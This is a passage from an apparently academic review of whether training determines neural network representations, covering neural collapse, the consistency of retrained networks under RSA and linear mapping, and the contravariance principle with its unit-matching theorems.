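Nelson and colleagues ask how much an earlier layer can differ between training runs if the network's final outputs are the same, rather than trying to recover individual units. Their answer depends on how much the rest of the network distorts distances.

Let $g$ be the function that the later layers compute from the hidden layer to the output. Suppose a second network gives the same outputs but has a different hidden layer and a different function $g'$, and that both $g$ and $g'$ preserve distances exactly. Then the distance between two stimuli in either hidden layer equals the distance between their outputs. The two hidden layers therefore have the same distances between stimuli, so they can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

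Real networks do not preserve distances exactly. If $g$ stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, Nelson and colleagues prove that the two hidden layers agree up to such a rigid change with an error of at most

$$\epsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ are constants that do not depend on the model. The bound shrinks slowly as distortion decreases. The square root is 0.46 when $L$ is 0.1, and still 0.14 when $L$ is 0.01.

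The theorem formally covers networks trained to categorise, but its condition is hard to meet in an ordinary classifier. With 512 penultimate units and ten logits, the readout's null space has at least 502 dimensions. The readout shrinks distances along these directions to zero, which violates the condition for every finite $L$.

Adding nonlinear layers between the hidden layer and the logits does not make the input–output function determine the hidden representation. At any given point, the output of a map from 512 units to ten logits can respond to at most ten independent directions of change, so to a first approximation it does not respond to at least 502 others. Nelson and colleagues point out that many common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, so that small changes to a layer cause changes of about the same size in the output, but this cannot hold for changes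 in those 502 directions.

The condition applies only to activations that occur, so it could be met only if all images produced activations on a surface of at most ten dimensions within the layer. The logits could then, in principle, preserve distances along that surface. For this to happen, the layer would have to discard nearly everything that doesn't affect the logits, such as the position of a cat in the picture. That is conceivable close to the output, but much less likely in early layers, where activity still varies with position, lighting and background.

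Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test in practice. The condition is more plausible for an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a hidden layer, because different images then require different outputs. A good classifier must give almost the same output for very different photographs of cats, and the better it does this, the less we can infer from its outputs about distances in earlier layers.

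## What the minimum of the training loss determines

Activity in the null space of the readout doesn't affect cross-entropy, but it does add to a penalty on large weights or activations. Minimising a regularised loss therefore constrains a network's representation much more than producing the right outputs does, as Braun and colleagues showed for linear networks with minimum-norm solutions. For classifiers, the strongest result of this kind concerns neural collapse, a state in which the penultimate layer gives the same response to every training image of a category, and the responses to different categories are all equally far apart.

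### The geometry of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three types of network on seven standard datasets. They kept training the networks after the errors on training images had vanished. As the loss continued to fall, four properties emerged:

- The penultimate activations for training images of the same category converged to the category's mean.
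- The category means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- Each category's readout weights came to point in the same direction as its centred mean.
- The network's answer became the category with the nearest mean.

The angle between the means follows from the symmetry. Scale the $K$ centred means to length one and call them $v_1,\dots,v_K$. They sum to zero, and every pair has the same cosine $c$, so

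$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_k v_k\Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With three categories, the cosine between any two means is −0.5, and the means form an equilateral triangle. With ten, the cosine is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees, and with 1,000 the means are almost at right angles. This arrangement is a simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle to more dimensions.

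Neural collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the characteristics of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and then gradually strengthen.

### Why a penalty and balanced categories produce it

Mixon, Parshall and Pi proposed a simple model of this process in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). Their unconstrained-features model treats the penultimate activations as numbers that training can set freely, on the grounds that a large enough network could produce almost any activations. The model keeps only the readout from the original network.

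Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed this model with a regularised cross-entropy loss. If $h_{k,i}$ is the activation for image $i$ of category $k$, $H$ is the table of all these activations and each category has $n$ images, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}(Wh_{k,i}+b,\;k)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2,$$

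where CE is the cross-entropy for one image and the $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties. Zhu and colleagues prove that every global minimum is collapsed if the categories are balanced and the layer has at least as many units as categories. (If the penalties are too strong, all the weights and activations shrink to zero instead.) The minimum is unique up to a rotation, so it determines the distances between stimuli but not the tuning of single units. With more units than categories, the model also has no inferior local minima in which training could get stuck.

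The penalty on activations explains why images of the same category share one response. For a fixed readout, each image's activation affects only its own cross-entropy and its own penalty. The sum of these two terms is bowl-shaped, and its single lowest point is the same for every image with the same label. Activity in the readout's null space adds to the penalty without reducing the cross-entropy, so it is zero at the minimum.

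Equal spacing depends on the categories being balanced, meaning that each has the same number of training examples. The smallest penalty on weights and activations that can produce a given table of logits is proportional to the sum of the table's singular values, which measure its size along independent directions. The whole loss can therefore be written as a convex function of the logits alone, so averaging equally good tables never makes the loss worse. When categories are balanced, exchanging "cat" and "truck" throughout leaves the loss unchanged. Averaging an optimal table over all such exchanges gives an optimal table with one logit for the right answer and another for every wrong answer. The weights and activations that produce this table with the smallest penalty form a simplex.

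The argument fails for unbalanced categories because swapping a common category with a rare one changes the loss. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) describe an extreme case, minority collapse, in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*. When a category's share of the training set falls below a critical level, its activations gather near the origin and the simplex breaks down.

*Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) analyses a version of the model with non-negative activations, as in networks that apply a ReLU before the readout. It proves that the category means are at right angles before centring and form a simplex afterwards. Two non-negative activation patterns can be at right angles only if no unit is active in both. Each unit at this minimum therefore responds to at most one category, which constrains tuning much more than uniqueness up to a rotation does. The minimum does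 not determine how many units respond to each category.

The unconstrained-features model does not include the images. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that real networks also collapsed when trained on random labels. Equal spacing therefore need not reflect anything about the objects in the images.

### From free activations to whole networks

A real network has to compute its activations from images, and the weights that do this add to the penalty. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that this extra penalty can become negligible in very deep networks. Their proof covers residual networks (ResNets) and transformers, in both of which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. If every category has the same number of training images and no two images are identical, every global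 minimum of the regularised loss is approximately collapsed. The deviation from exact collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth.

A simple example shows how depth reduces the sum of squared weights a network needs. Suppose each block multiplies its input by $1+w$, and the network has to multiply a number by $e$, about 2.72. One block needs a weight of 1.72, whose square is 2.95. Ten blocks need weights of only 0.105 each, and their squares add up to 0.11. With a hundred blocks the total is 0.01. Similarly, a deep residual network can move the activations for each training image to almost any position while keeping the sum of its squared weights small.

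This calculation assumes one layer of weights per block. With two layers, the correction is a product of two weights, and the total penalty no longer vanishes as depth increases. The theorem then requires the penalty on all layers except the last to weaken with depth. Súkeník and colleagues leave open what the minimum looks like when the penalty stays fixed, although they give a dataset for which it does not approach collapse. This matters for standard image networks such as ResNet-18, which has two layers of weights per block.

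They also trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 passes through the training data. The deeper networks collapsed more fully, including those trained on standard image collections, so the effect is not confined to exact minima of infinitely deep networks.

Whether a shallow network collapses at its minimum depends more on its data. Hong and Ling show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer may not collapse, however wide it is. This depends on the number of input dimensions, the number of images and how well separated the categories already are. A network with two hidden layers does collapse if its first layer is wide enough. Hong and Ling penalise the last hidden layer's activations instead of the earlier weights, so their results do not directly describe ordinary weight decay (a penalty on squared weights).

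### Arrangements that beat collapse

Additional layers without residual connections can make collapse suboptimal. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) extends the unconstrained-features model to several ReLU layers, trained with squared error and a penalty on every layer. It constructs solutions with a lower loss than collapse when there are at least four layers and six or more categories, or three layers and ten or more categories.

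The more consecutive layers carry a penalty, the more the total penalty depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy. A simplex of ten categories occupies nine dimensions, so an arrangement that separates the categories in fewer dimensions can have a lower total loss. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, prove a similar result for cross-entropy. One of their solutions with a lower loss than the simplex arranges the categories in opposite pairs. The cosine is −1 between the two members of a pair and 0 between categories from different pairs, so ten categories need only five dimensions.

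The loss does not depend on which categories form the pairs. "Cat" could be opposite "dog" or "truck", and there are 945 ways to pair ten categories. If two networks have no pairs in common, the correlation between the RDMs of their category means is −0.125, even though their losses are identical. More generally, the minimum cannot determine a unique RDM if the model's best solution does not space the categories equally, because exchanging category labels then changes the distances but not the loss.

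Residual connections remove this advantage, because a residual block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged and adds no penalty. So the 2025 theorem for deep residual networks does not contradict the 2024 result.

Training often produces collapse even in models where other arrangements have a lower loss. Garrod and Keating prove that, with a small enough penalty, some collapsed solutions have no direction of downward curvature, so gradient descent can settle there. They also find that the set of collapsed solutions grows faster with network width than the sets of lower-dimensional ones. In experiments by Súkeník and colleagues (2024), networks with wide layers and weak weight decay tended to collapse, while those with narrow layers and strong weight decay tended to use fewer dimensions. The geometry of a trained network can therefore depend on layer width, weight decay and the course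 of training, even when the task is the same.

The structure of a task can also favour fewer dimensions. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. A simplex would need 96 dimensions for the 97 possible answers, but the networks arranged them around a circle instead. Tan and colleagues calculate that the simplex has a limited advantage in cross-entropy, while the circle reduces the weight decay penalty by an amount that grows with the number of categories, $K$. Above a critical strength of weight decay, proportional to $1/K$, the circle has the lower total loss.

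The circle represents graded relations among the categories, but it is not unique. Their theory allows consecutive numbers to be any whole number of steps apart on the circle, from 1 to 48. These 48 arrangements have different RDMs, although all of them reflect the structure of addition.

### Accuracy without collapse

Collapse depends on more than getting the training labels right. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained networks with cross-entropy for 600 passes through the data. The networks classified every training image correctly from the tenth pass onwards, but the ratio of variance within categories to variance between them never fell below 0.076. Rupa's usual criterion for collapse was 0.01, which networks could reach after a switch from cross-entropy to squared error.

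Zhu and colleagues found collapse with three training algorithms, all using weight decay. But Rupa cites a proof that a common form of weight decay, used in the algorithm AdamW, prevents networks from converging to collapse. Hong and Ling also cite evidence that networks trained without regularisation can fit their training data without collapsing. A brain model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether its penultimate layer has the collapsed geometry.

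Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that networks trained on less than one full pass through a very large dataset can perform as well as collapsed networks without collapsing.

### New images and earlier layers

A network that collapses on its training images may not collapse on the new images that neuroscientists use. Hui and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. With larger training sets, responses collapsed more on test images and less on training images. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers who study neural collapse reported that it also occurs on test images, but much more slowly. The disagreement is partly about whether slow, incomplete convergence counts as collapse.

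The training loss constrains the representations of images from new categories even less. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks on successive groups of CIFAR-100 categories. For categories outside the current training set, the average activity was almost at right angles to the space containing the trained category means. In a collapsed network, the readout weights lie in that space, so directions at right angles to it are in the readout's null space. The differences between new categories may therefore lie mainly in directions that the simplex does not constrain. These differences matter when the test objects come from new categories, as in the 2014 study of IT.

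The unconstrained-features model cannot describe earlier layers because it replaces them with free variables. Súkeník and colleagues show that in very deep residual networks, any fixed number of final layers also approaches collapse. They leave open what happens across a fixed fraction of the network's depth. Their proof uses a network that moves the activations for one training image at a time along a chosen path. As depth increases, the total penalty on these movements goes to zero, so very different paths through the earlier layers can have nearly the same loss.

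### A unique layer with no graded similarity

A fully collapsed layer would be a poor model of how the brain represents objects. It would respond identically to a cat seen from the front and a cat seen from the side. "Cat" would be exactly as far from "dog" as from "truck", although people find cats and dogs more alike than cats and trucks.

For images on which collapse is complete, the layer's activations contain only the category labels, so a linear regression from the activations would predict IT exactly as well as one from the labels. In the 2014 study, the labels alone predicted IT clearly worse than the network did. Collapse removes differences within categories, so it cannot explain a match with IT that depends on them.

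Collapse also causes a problem for RSA. The correlation between two RDMs is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the stimuli are one image from each category, or the category means, all the distances in a collapsed layer's RDM are equal, so their standard deviation is zero. The correlation between two such RDMs is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Linear CKA would give the same pair of layers a perfect score of 1.

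Near collapse, the correlation between RDMs is defined but can be misleading. Suppose the distances among three category means are 1.73, 1.73 and 1.74 in one network, and 1.74, 1.73 and 1.73 in another. Corresponding distances differ by less than one per cent, but the correlation is −0.5. A low correlation between category means in retrained networks can therefore reflect tiny departures from the same simplex, so it helps to check how much the distances vary before interpreting it.

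## How far retrained networks agree in practice

The constructions described so far show how different two networks can be while doing the same task. To find out how different they usually are, researchers train the same architecture several times from different random seeds and compare the resulting networks. They consistently find that early layers are similar across networks and deeper layers less so. Their estimates of the gap vary widely, partly because they measure it differently.

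### Early attempts to match units

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained the four copies of the 2012 ImageNet network that Dong, Wang and Hu later cited. They matched each unit in one copy with the unit in the same layer of another copy whose responses correlated most strongly with its own. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts. But 17 per cent of units in the first layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, a lenient threshold that corresponds to only a quarter of the variance. The share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent in the next three layers, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth.

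A unit without a partner may still correspond to a group of units. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters for human faces where another uses five, which would leave one filter unpaired. They predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other copy's units, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. About five units were enough to predict a unit well in the first layer, and two or three in the second. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty. They could not tell whether those representations differed or the fitting procedure had failed.

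Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched for matching groups of units across retrained networks of two standard types, VGG and ResNet. They count two groups as matching if every unit in each group is nearly a weighted sum of the units in the other. In most convolutional layers of the deep networks, almost no units belonged to any matching group. Layers near the input matched better, as did layers near the output when the networks were accurate, but small matching groups were rare even there.

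This is a strict test. If the permitted error is 0.3 of a unit's overall activity, for example, the other group must account for 91 per cent of the unit's squared activity. The search also discards units that fail, which leaves fewer units from which to predict the rest. Moderate disagreement spread over many units can therefore result in no match. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned completely different representations or whether their measure was a poor one, and later results mostly suggest that the measure was poor.

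### Ten copies and a thousand images

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, applied the methods neuroscientists use to compare networks with brains. They trained ten copies of each of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The copies saw the same images in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy varied little between copies of the same network, from 84.4 to 85.9 per cent for the nine-layer All-CNN-C and from 77.6 to 78.95 per cent for the seven-layer All-CNN-7.

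Every copy then processed the same 1,000 test images, 100 from each category. For each layer, Mehrer and colleagues computed an RDM with 499,500 distances. They defined representational consistency as the squared correlation between two copies' RDMs, and averaged it over the 45 pairs. Consistency was high in the first layers but fell with depth, to 44 per cent in All-CNN-C and 71 per cent in All-CNN-7.

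Changing the starting weights reduced consistency about as much as replacing every training image. The image comparison used pairs of networks that had the same starting weights but were trained on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 images, with the same ten categories in each half.

Mehrer and colleagues also trained ten copies of AlexNet, an updated version of the 2012 network, on ImageNet. Consistency was lowest, at 62 per cent, in fc6, two layers before the output. It rose again to 84 per cent in the penultimate layer, so consistency does not always keep falling until the output. AlexNet's training also included a stronger penalty on large weights and a technique called dropout. Both may affect consistency, so the harder task is not necessarily the reason for this higher figure.

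### Agreement on categories, disagreement on images

To locate the disagreement, Mehrer and colleagues replaced the individual images with the ten category means. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, consistency was 0.88 for the means and 0.44 for the images. The means of randomly chosen groups of images agreed less (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.81), so averaging alone does not explain the difference. When Mehrer and colleagues used only distances between images of the same category, consistency fell with depth about as much as it had for the whole RDM.

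They argue that the training objective rewards separating the categories but leaves open where each image lies within its category. The objective doesn't prescribe how the categories are arranged either, yet the copies largely agreed on the arrangement. This may be because some categories look alike, as with cats and dogs, which were neighbours in Nielsen and colleagues' two-unit networks. The high figure for the category means also shows that the distances between categories varied, and in much the same way from copy to copy. Under complete neural collapse, those distances would all be equal.

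The placement of images within a category can greatly affect representational consistency. Suppose a layer places two photographs of cats at 0 and 2 on a line, and two photographs of dogs at 3 and 5. A second copy of the layer is identical except that the two cats are swapped. In both copies, the category means are 1 and 4, and a boundary at 2.5 separates cats from dogs. But the representational consistency between the copies is only 0.02, because moving an image within its category also changes its distance to every image in the other categories. Pairs of images from different categories make up 90 per cent of the RDMs in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

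If the dogs are at 10 and 12 instead, exchanging the cats gives a consistency of 0.84. The cats' positions differ between the copies as much as before, but the large distance between the categories now dominates the score.

This helps to explain the effect of dropout, which silences a random share of units at each training step. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of All-CNN-C at each of nine dropout levels. Consistency in the last layer rose from 44 per cent without dropout to 64.7 per cent with 60 per cent dropout. Applying dropout during testing too, and averaging ten RDMs for each copy, raised it to 67.8 per cent. Images also clustered more tightly by category, so part of the gain may come from sharper categories rather than closer agreement about individual images. With 80 per cent dropout the clusters were tighter still, but the category means agreed less and overall consistency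 fell.

*Dogs aren't Cars*, a contribution to a 2026 competition on comparing representations, makes a related criticism of CKA. When the stimuli span many categories, agreement about the categories dominates the score, so CKA mostly reflects that both networks can do the task. The lowest-capacity networks agreed most by this measure. When the stimuli were all dogs of various breeds, disagreement within the category became visible. The paper compared different models rather than different seeds, but its results suggest that a high score on varied photographs is weak evidence of agreement about individual images.

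### How much depends on the distance measure

The 44 per cent figure was calculated using correlation distance, a common choice in neuroscience. This is one minus the correlation, across units, between the responses to two images. With Euclidean distance, consistency in the same layer was 74 per cent. Euclidean distance also reflects how strongly each image activates the layer overall, and Mehrer and colleagues suggest that this can mask subtler differences between patterns. Consistency was lower when they first scaled the responses to the same length.

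Correlation distance also changes when a representation rotates, so RSA is unaffected by rotations only if it uses a suitable distance. For example, two units might respond to one image with activities of 2 and 1, and to another with 1 and 2. The first unit is more active for the first image and the second unit for the second image, so the correlation between the two responses is −1 and the correlation distance is 2. Rotating the responses by 20 degrees turns them into about (1.54, 1.62) and (0.26, 2.22). The second unit is now more active for both images, so the correlation is 1 and the correlation distance is zero. The Euclidean distance between the responses is 1.41 both before and after the rotation.

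Some of the measured disagreement could therefore come from rotations that have no effect on a linear readout. Subtracting each unit's average response before computing the distances reduces this problem, but it raised consistency only a little. The choice of distance greatly affects the size of the disagreement, but consistency fell considerably with depth under every distance that Mehrer and colleagues tried.

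### Agreement appears early in training

Mehrer and colleagues tracked the last layer in copies of All-CNN-C through 350 passes over the training images. The copies' representations were highly consistent after the first pass, but consistency then fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.91). After about 50 passes, each copy's representation was fairly stable and distinct from the others.

Mehrer and colleagues conclude that training on the task increases individual differences between networks. However, accuracy and disagreement both grew during training, so their correlation doesn't show that better accuracy makes retrained networks disagree more. Comparisons between finished networks suggest the opposite. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), describes earlier work in which wider networks and those that generalised better were more alike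 across seeds. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that pretrained vision models also agree more when they generalise better, although those models differ in more than their seeds.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of larger networks (ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers) on ImageNet from different seeds. For each layer, they found the rotation that best aligned the two copies, then correlated the aligned responses on held-out images. Nearly all the eventual agreement appeared during the first pass through the training images. Agreement then levelled off, or in some cases fell slightly, while accuracy continued to improve.

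Kapoor and colleagues infer that most of the agreement comes from the images and architecture that the copies share, and little from the final solution to the task. The fact that most of the agreement appears in the first pass through ImageNet does not establish this, because that pass includes more than a million labelled photographs, so the labels could already have shaped the layers. Better evidence comes from two ResNet-50s that they trained without labels, which also reached most of their agreement in the first pass. Early agreement evidently does not require labels, though labels may still contribute to it when present.

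Architecture alone can produce some agreement. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared untrained copies of vision networks by finding the ten images closest to each image in each copy. Two copies shared between 72 and 89 per cent of these neighbours, depending on the type of network. But training moved every network far from its initial arrangement of the images, so the agreement between trained copies cannot simply be left over from the start. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, training raised the average alignment by 145 per cent in the first half of the layers and by 494 per cent in the second half.

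Differences between retrained networks may also arise early. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) shows maps of one layer at ten points in training. Runs that differed only in their random seed soon developed markedly different maps, and the differences lasted. The maps are illustrations and do not measure how much of the representation differed.

### What kind of transformation relates the copies

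For each layer, Kapoor and colleagues compared the best linear map with the best rotation and the best one-to-one pairing of units. Rotation aligned the copies nearly as well as an unrestricted linear map, so stretching and shearing accounted for little of the difference between the copies. Alignment was strongest in the first layers. In deeper layers, they reported correlations above 0.5, but a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to only a quarter of the variance.

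Pairing single units gave lower scores, between 0.20 and 0.80 across the layers of the four convolutional networks. These scores usually fell further when Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one copy before pairing the units. In one ResNet-18 layer, the original score was three times the rotated one. The copies therefore shared some single-unit tuning as well as their overall geometry.

The ReLU nonlinearity is a likely explanation for this shared tuning. Its outputs are never negative, and the only rotations or reflections that keep every non-negative pattern non-negative are reorderings of the units. Real activations occupy only some of these patterns, so other rotations may be possible in practice. Kapoor and colleagues found no such tuning in vision transformers, which use a different nonlinearity.

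In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues looked more closely at the nonlinearity. They treated AlexNets with different seeds as a population of individuals. These networks learned without category labels, by telling individual images apart, so the results bear on categorisation only indirectly. Within each layer, they compared the networks twice, first on the units' summed inputs before the nonlinearity and then on their activations after it.

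The summed inputs of two copies were close to linearly related at every layer, but after the nonlinearity, linear regression achieved only moderate scores, especially in the middle layers. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation between closer and weaker linear agreement "zippering", and Yamins and Nayebi offer a theory of why it should occur.

A nonlinearity can disrupt a linear relation between two copies of a network. Suppose two units in one copy have summed inputs of −0.5 and 1 for one image, and −2 and 1 for another. A unit in the second copy has a summed input equal to the total of those two, which is 0.5 for the first image and −1 for the second. After ReLU, the first copy's units have activations of 0 and 1 for both images, while the second copy's unit has an activation of 0.5 for the first image and 0 for the second. No function of the first copy's two activations can predict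 that difference, even though the summed inputs were perfectly linearly related.

Thobani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that always increases and can therefore be inverted. To predict one copy's activations from another's, they undid the nonlinearity, applied a linear map, and reapplied the nonlinearity. This worked much better than ordinary regression. A flexible seven-layer network, trained on a million response patterns to make the same predictions, did not do substantially better. Much of the apparent disagreement between these copies came from using only linear maps to compare them.

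They generalise this idea as the Inter-Animal Transform Class, the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individuals as accurately as possible. Pairing single units is too strict for their networks because it misses real agreement, while a very flexible mapping is too loose because it makes different layers look alike. The three-step mapping predicted responses in the same layer of another copy well and still distinguished different layers. A version of it also predicted responses between mice better than linear regression did, which suggests that the result is not limited to artificial networks. It offered no clear advantage in human brain scans, perhaps because the scans are too coarse.

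### Unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues also tested their ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or swapped textures. Early layers agreed about as well as they did on ordinary photographs, but deeper layers agreed less. In those deeper layers, agreement was lowest on the sets where the networks were least accurate.

This is the pattern to expect if training constrains a network mainly on images like those in its training set. So even if the deeper layers of retrained networks agree on ordinary photographs, they may not agree on line drawings or artificial stimuli.

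### High and low scores for the same networks

Dong and colleagues found that a linear map explained 63 to 88 per cent of the variance between pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mehrer and colleagues found a consistency of only 44 per cent on the same dataset, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

In a simplified case, each unit's responses in one copy correlate at $r$ with those of its counterpart in the other, after the best rotation. Assume also that the responses follow bell curves and vary equally and independently in all directions. Linear regression then explains $r^2$ of the variance. For any pair of images, the difference between a unit's two responses also correlates at $r$ across the copies, and the squares of these differences correlate at $r^2$. A squared Euclidean distance is the sum of such squares over all units, so the RDMs correlate at $r^2$ as well.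 Representational consistency squares that correlation again:

$$\text{aligned correlation}=r,\qquad \text{explained variance}=r^2,\qquad \text{consistency}=r^4.$$

If $r$ is 0.8, the same two layers score 0.80 on Kapoor and colleagues' scale, 0.64 on Dong and colleagues', and 0.41 on Mehrer and colleagues'. By this conversion, the CIFAR-10 pairs' explained variance corresponds to a consistency of 40 to 77 per cent, which includes both 44 and 71. The conversion is only approximate, because real layers have clusters and directions of unequal variance, and Mehrer and colleagues used correlation distance. But it shows that a high regression score and a much lower consistency can describe the same amount of agreement.

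Real differences in geometry, such as a stretched axis, can widen the gap between linear predictivity and RDM agreement, but Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that stretching has a modest effect in the networks they tested. So when a study reports high linear predictivity and low RDM agreement, it is worth converting the scores to a common scale and checking the distance measure before concluding that the geometry differs.

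### What a feature in one network can show

Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and drawing conclusions from groups of them. A researcher who studies only one network cannot tell which of its features would reappear in a network trained from a different seed. The layout of the categories and much of the tuning in the first layers probably would. There is much less reason to expect this of a single unit in a middle layer, the arrangement of images within a category, or a deep layer's response to unfamiliar stimuli.

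High average agreement between two copies of a network does not show that they share a particular feature. If a linear map from one copy to the other explains 80 per cent of the variance, the feature may lie entirely in the remaining 20 per cent. The direct test is to retrain the network and look for the feature in each new copy, using a mapping suited to the claim. Testing a claim about what a single unit responds to requires finding a matching unit in each copy, while a linear readout is enough to test whether a layer carries certain information.

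A researcher who notices a feature in one network should not count that network as evidence of how common the feature is, because they chose the feature after seeing it there. If nine more copies trained from different seeds all have it, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in at least 72 per cent of seeds. They still would not know whether the labels, the images or the architecture produced it, since all the copies share them.

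Some summary scores vary much less across seeds than individual features do. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) trained five copies of a network with each of several learning rules and compared them with human brain scans. In the early visual area V1, the standard deviation of the similarity scores across seeds was at most 0.006, and untrained networks scored 0.031 higher than those with standard training. One copy per learning rule would probably have given the same ranking in V1. In the later visual area IT, all the scores were below 0.01, so their small spread is only weak evidence that the copies represented objects in the same way.

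Agreement with other copies also does not reliably identify the best brain model. Mehrer (2019), in *Computational models of the human visual cortex*, tested whether the copies that agreed most with the others also best matched human inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The relation was statistically significant in only one of four combinations of training images and brain data.

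## Whether hard tasks leave only one solution

Networks trained from different seeds have internal representations that are far more similar than equal accuracy requires. The main argument for uniqueness is that the task causes this similarity. If a task is hard enough, few networks can do it, and those few may have to represent objects in similar ways. The counterexamples to uniqueness would then apply mainly to easy tasks and oversized networks.

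### The contravariance principle

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) gave the name "contravariance principle" to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. In their thought experiment, one network has to tell two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background, and another has to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The first network could count dark pixels or look for a corner in one place. Far fewer networks can do the second task, because such shortcuts would fail on photographs.

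Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first can also solve the second. By this definition, naming the breed of every cat and dog is harder than telling cats from dogs, because the breed tells you whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The solutions to the harder task are then a subset of the solutions to the easier one, which is why Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology. They don't claim that any task has a unique solution. Based on the principle, they recommend training networks and testing animals on demanding natural tasks, since a simplified task may have many solutions with little in common.

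The solutions that remain when a task gets harder are not necessarily more similar to each other. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie at every point from 0 to 10 on a line, and a harder task leaves only 0 and 10. The two remaining solutions are as far apart as any were before. A network with enough units can also add activity in the readout's null space without changing its output, however hard the task is. The principle therefore needs a limit on the size of the network. Cao and Yamins accept this in a footnote, saying that the approach works best with networks just large enough for the task.

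### From linear agreement to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems about which parts of two networks must agree. They compare each unit's summed input, before the nonlinearity. They prove that if two networks' summed inputs are linearly related at one layer and again at the next, then every *used* unit in the earlier layer has its own matching unit in the other network, with the same summed input up to a scale factor.

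A unit in a ReLU network counts as used if its summed input crosses zero, so that it is on for some inputs and off for others, and if it has at least one nonzero weight to the next layer. A unit that never switches off behaves like a linear unit, so the surrounding weights could replace it.

The proof relies on the fact that an invertible linear map cannot straighten a path that has a kink. Let network A have two units with summed inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let network B have two units with summed inputs $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. The two layers are linearly related, but their units differ. Hold $z_2$ at 5 and raise $z_1$ from −1 to 1. A's first unit outputs zero until $z_1$ reaches zero, and then its output rises, so the path of summed inputs in A's next layer has a kink at that point. In B, one summed input rises from 4 to 6 and the other from −6 to −4. Neither crosses zero, so the path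 in B's next layer is straight, and the two next layers are not linearly related. For both layers to be linearly related, the kinks have to be in the same places, and the position of a unit's kink determines its summed input up to scale.

In the ReLU version, the scale factor can be negative, so a unit that responds only when $z$ is above zero can match one that responds only when $z$ is below zero. Their kinks coincide, but they are never active for the same image, and a neuroscientist recording from them would describe their tuning as opposite.

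Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many used units it forces a layer to have. Let $m$ be the smallest number of used units in that layer with which any network of the given architecture can reach a chosen loss. If network A reaches that loss and its layer has $d$ units, then

$$\text{share of A's units with a match} \ge \frac{m}{d}.$$

If the task requires 300 of 400 units to be used, at least 75 per cent must match, but if it requires only 40, the guarantee falls to 10 per cent. More may match in practice, because the theorem covers every unit that A actually uses. The task would not require those extra matches, which would depend on how training happened to use the other units.

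### From the last layer back to the first

The theorem about adjacent layers assumes that the networks already agree linearly, which is much of what a defender of uniqueness has to show. A further theorem assumes linear agreement only at the last compared layer. If the networks are also minimal and their weights avoid certain exceptional values, then all the earlier compared layers match unit by unit.

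The argument works backwards. The summed inputs at the last layer have the form

$$b + \sum_j v_j\,\varphi(g_j(x)),$$

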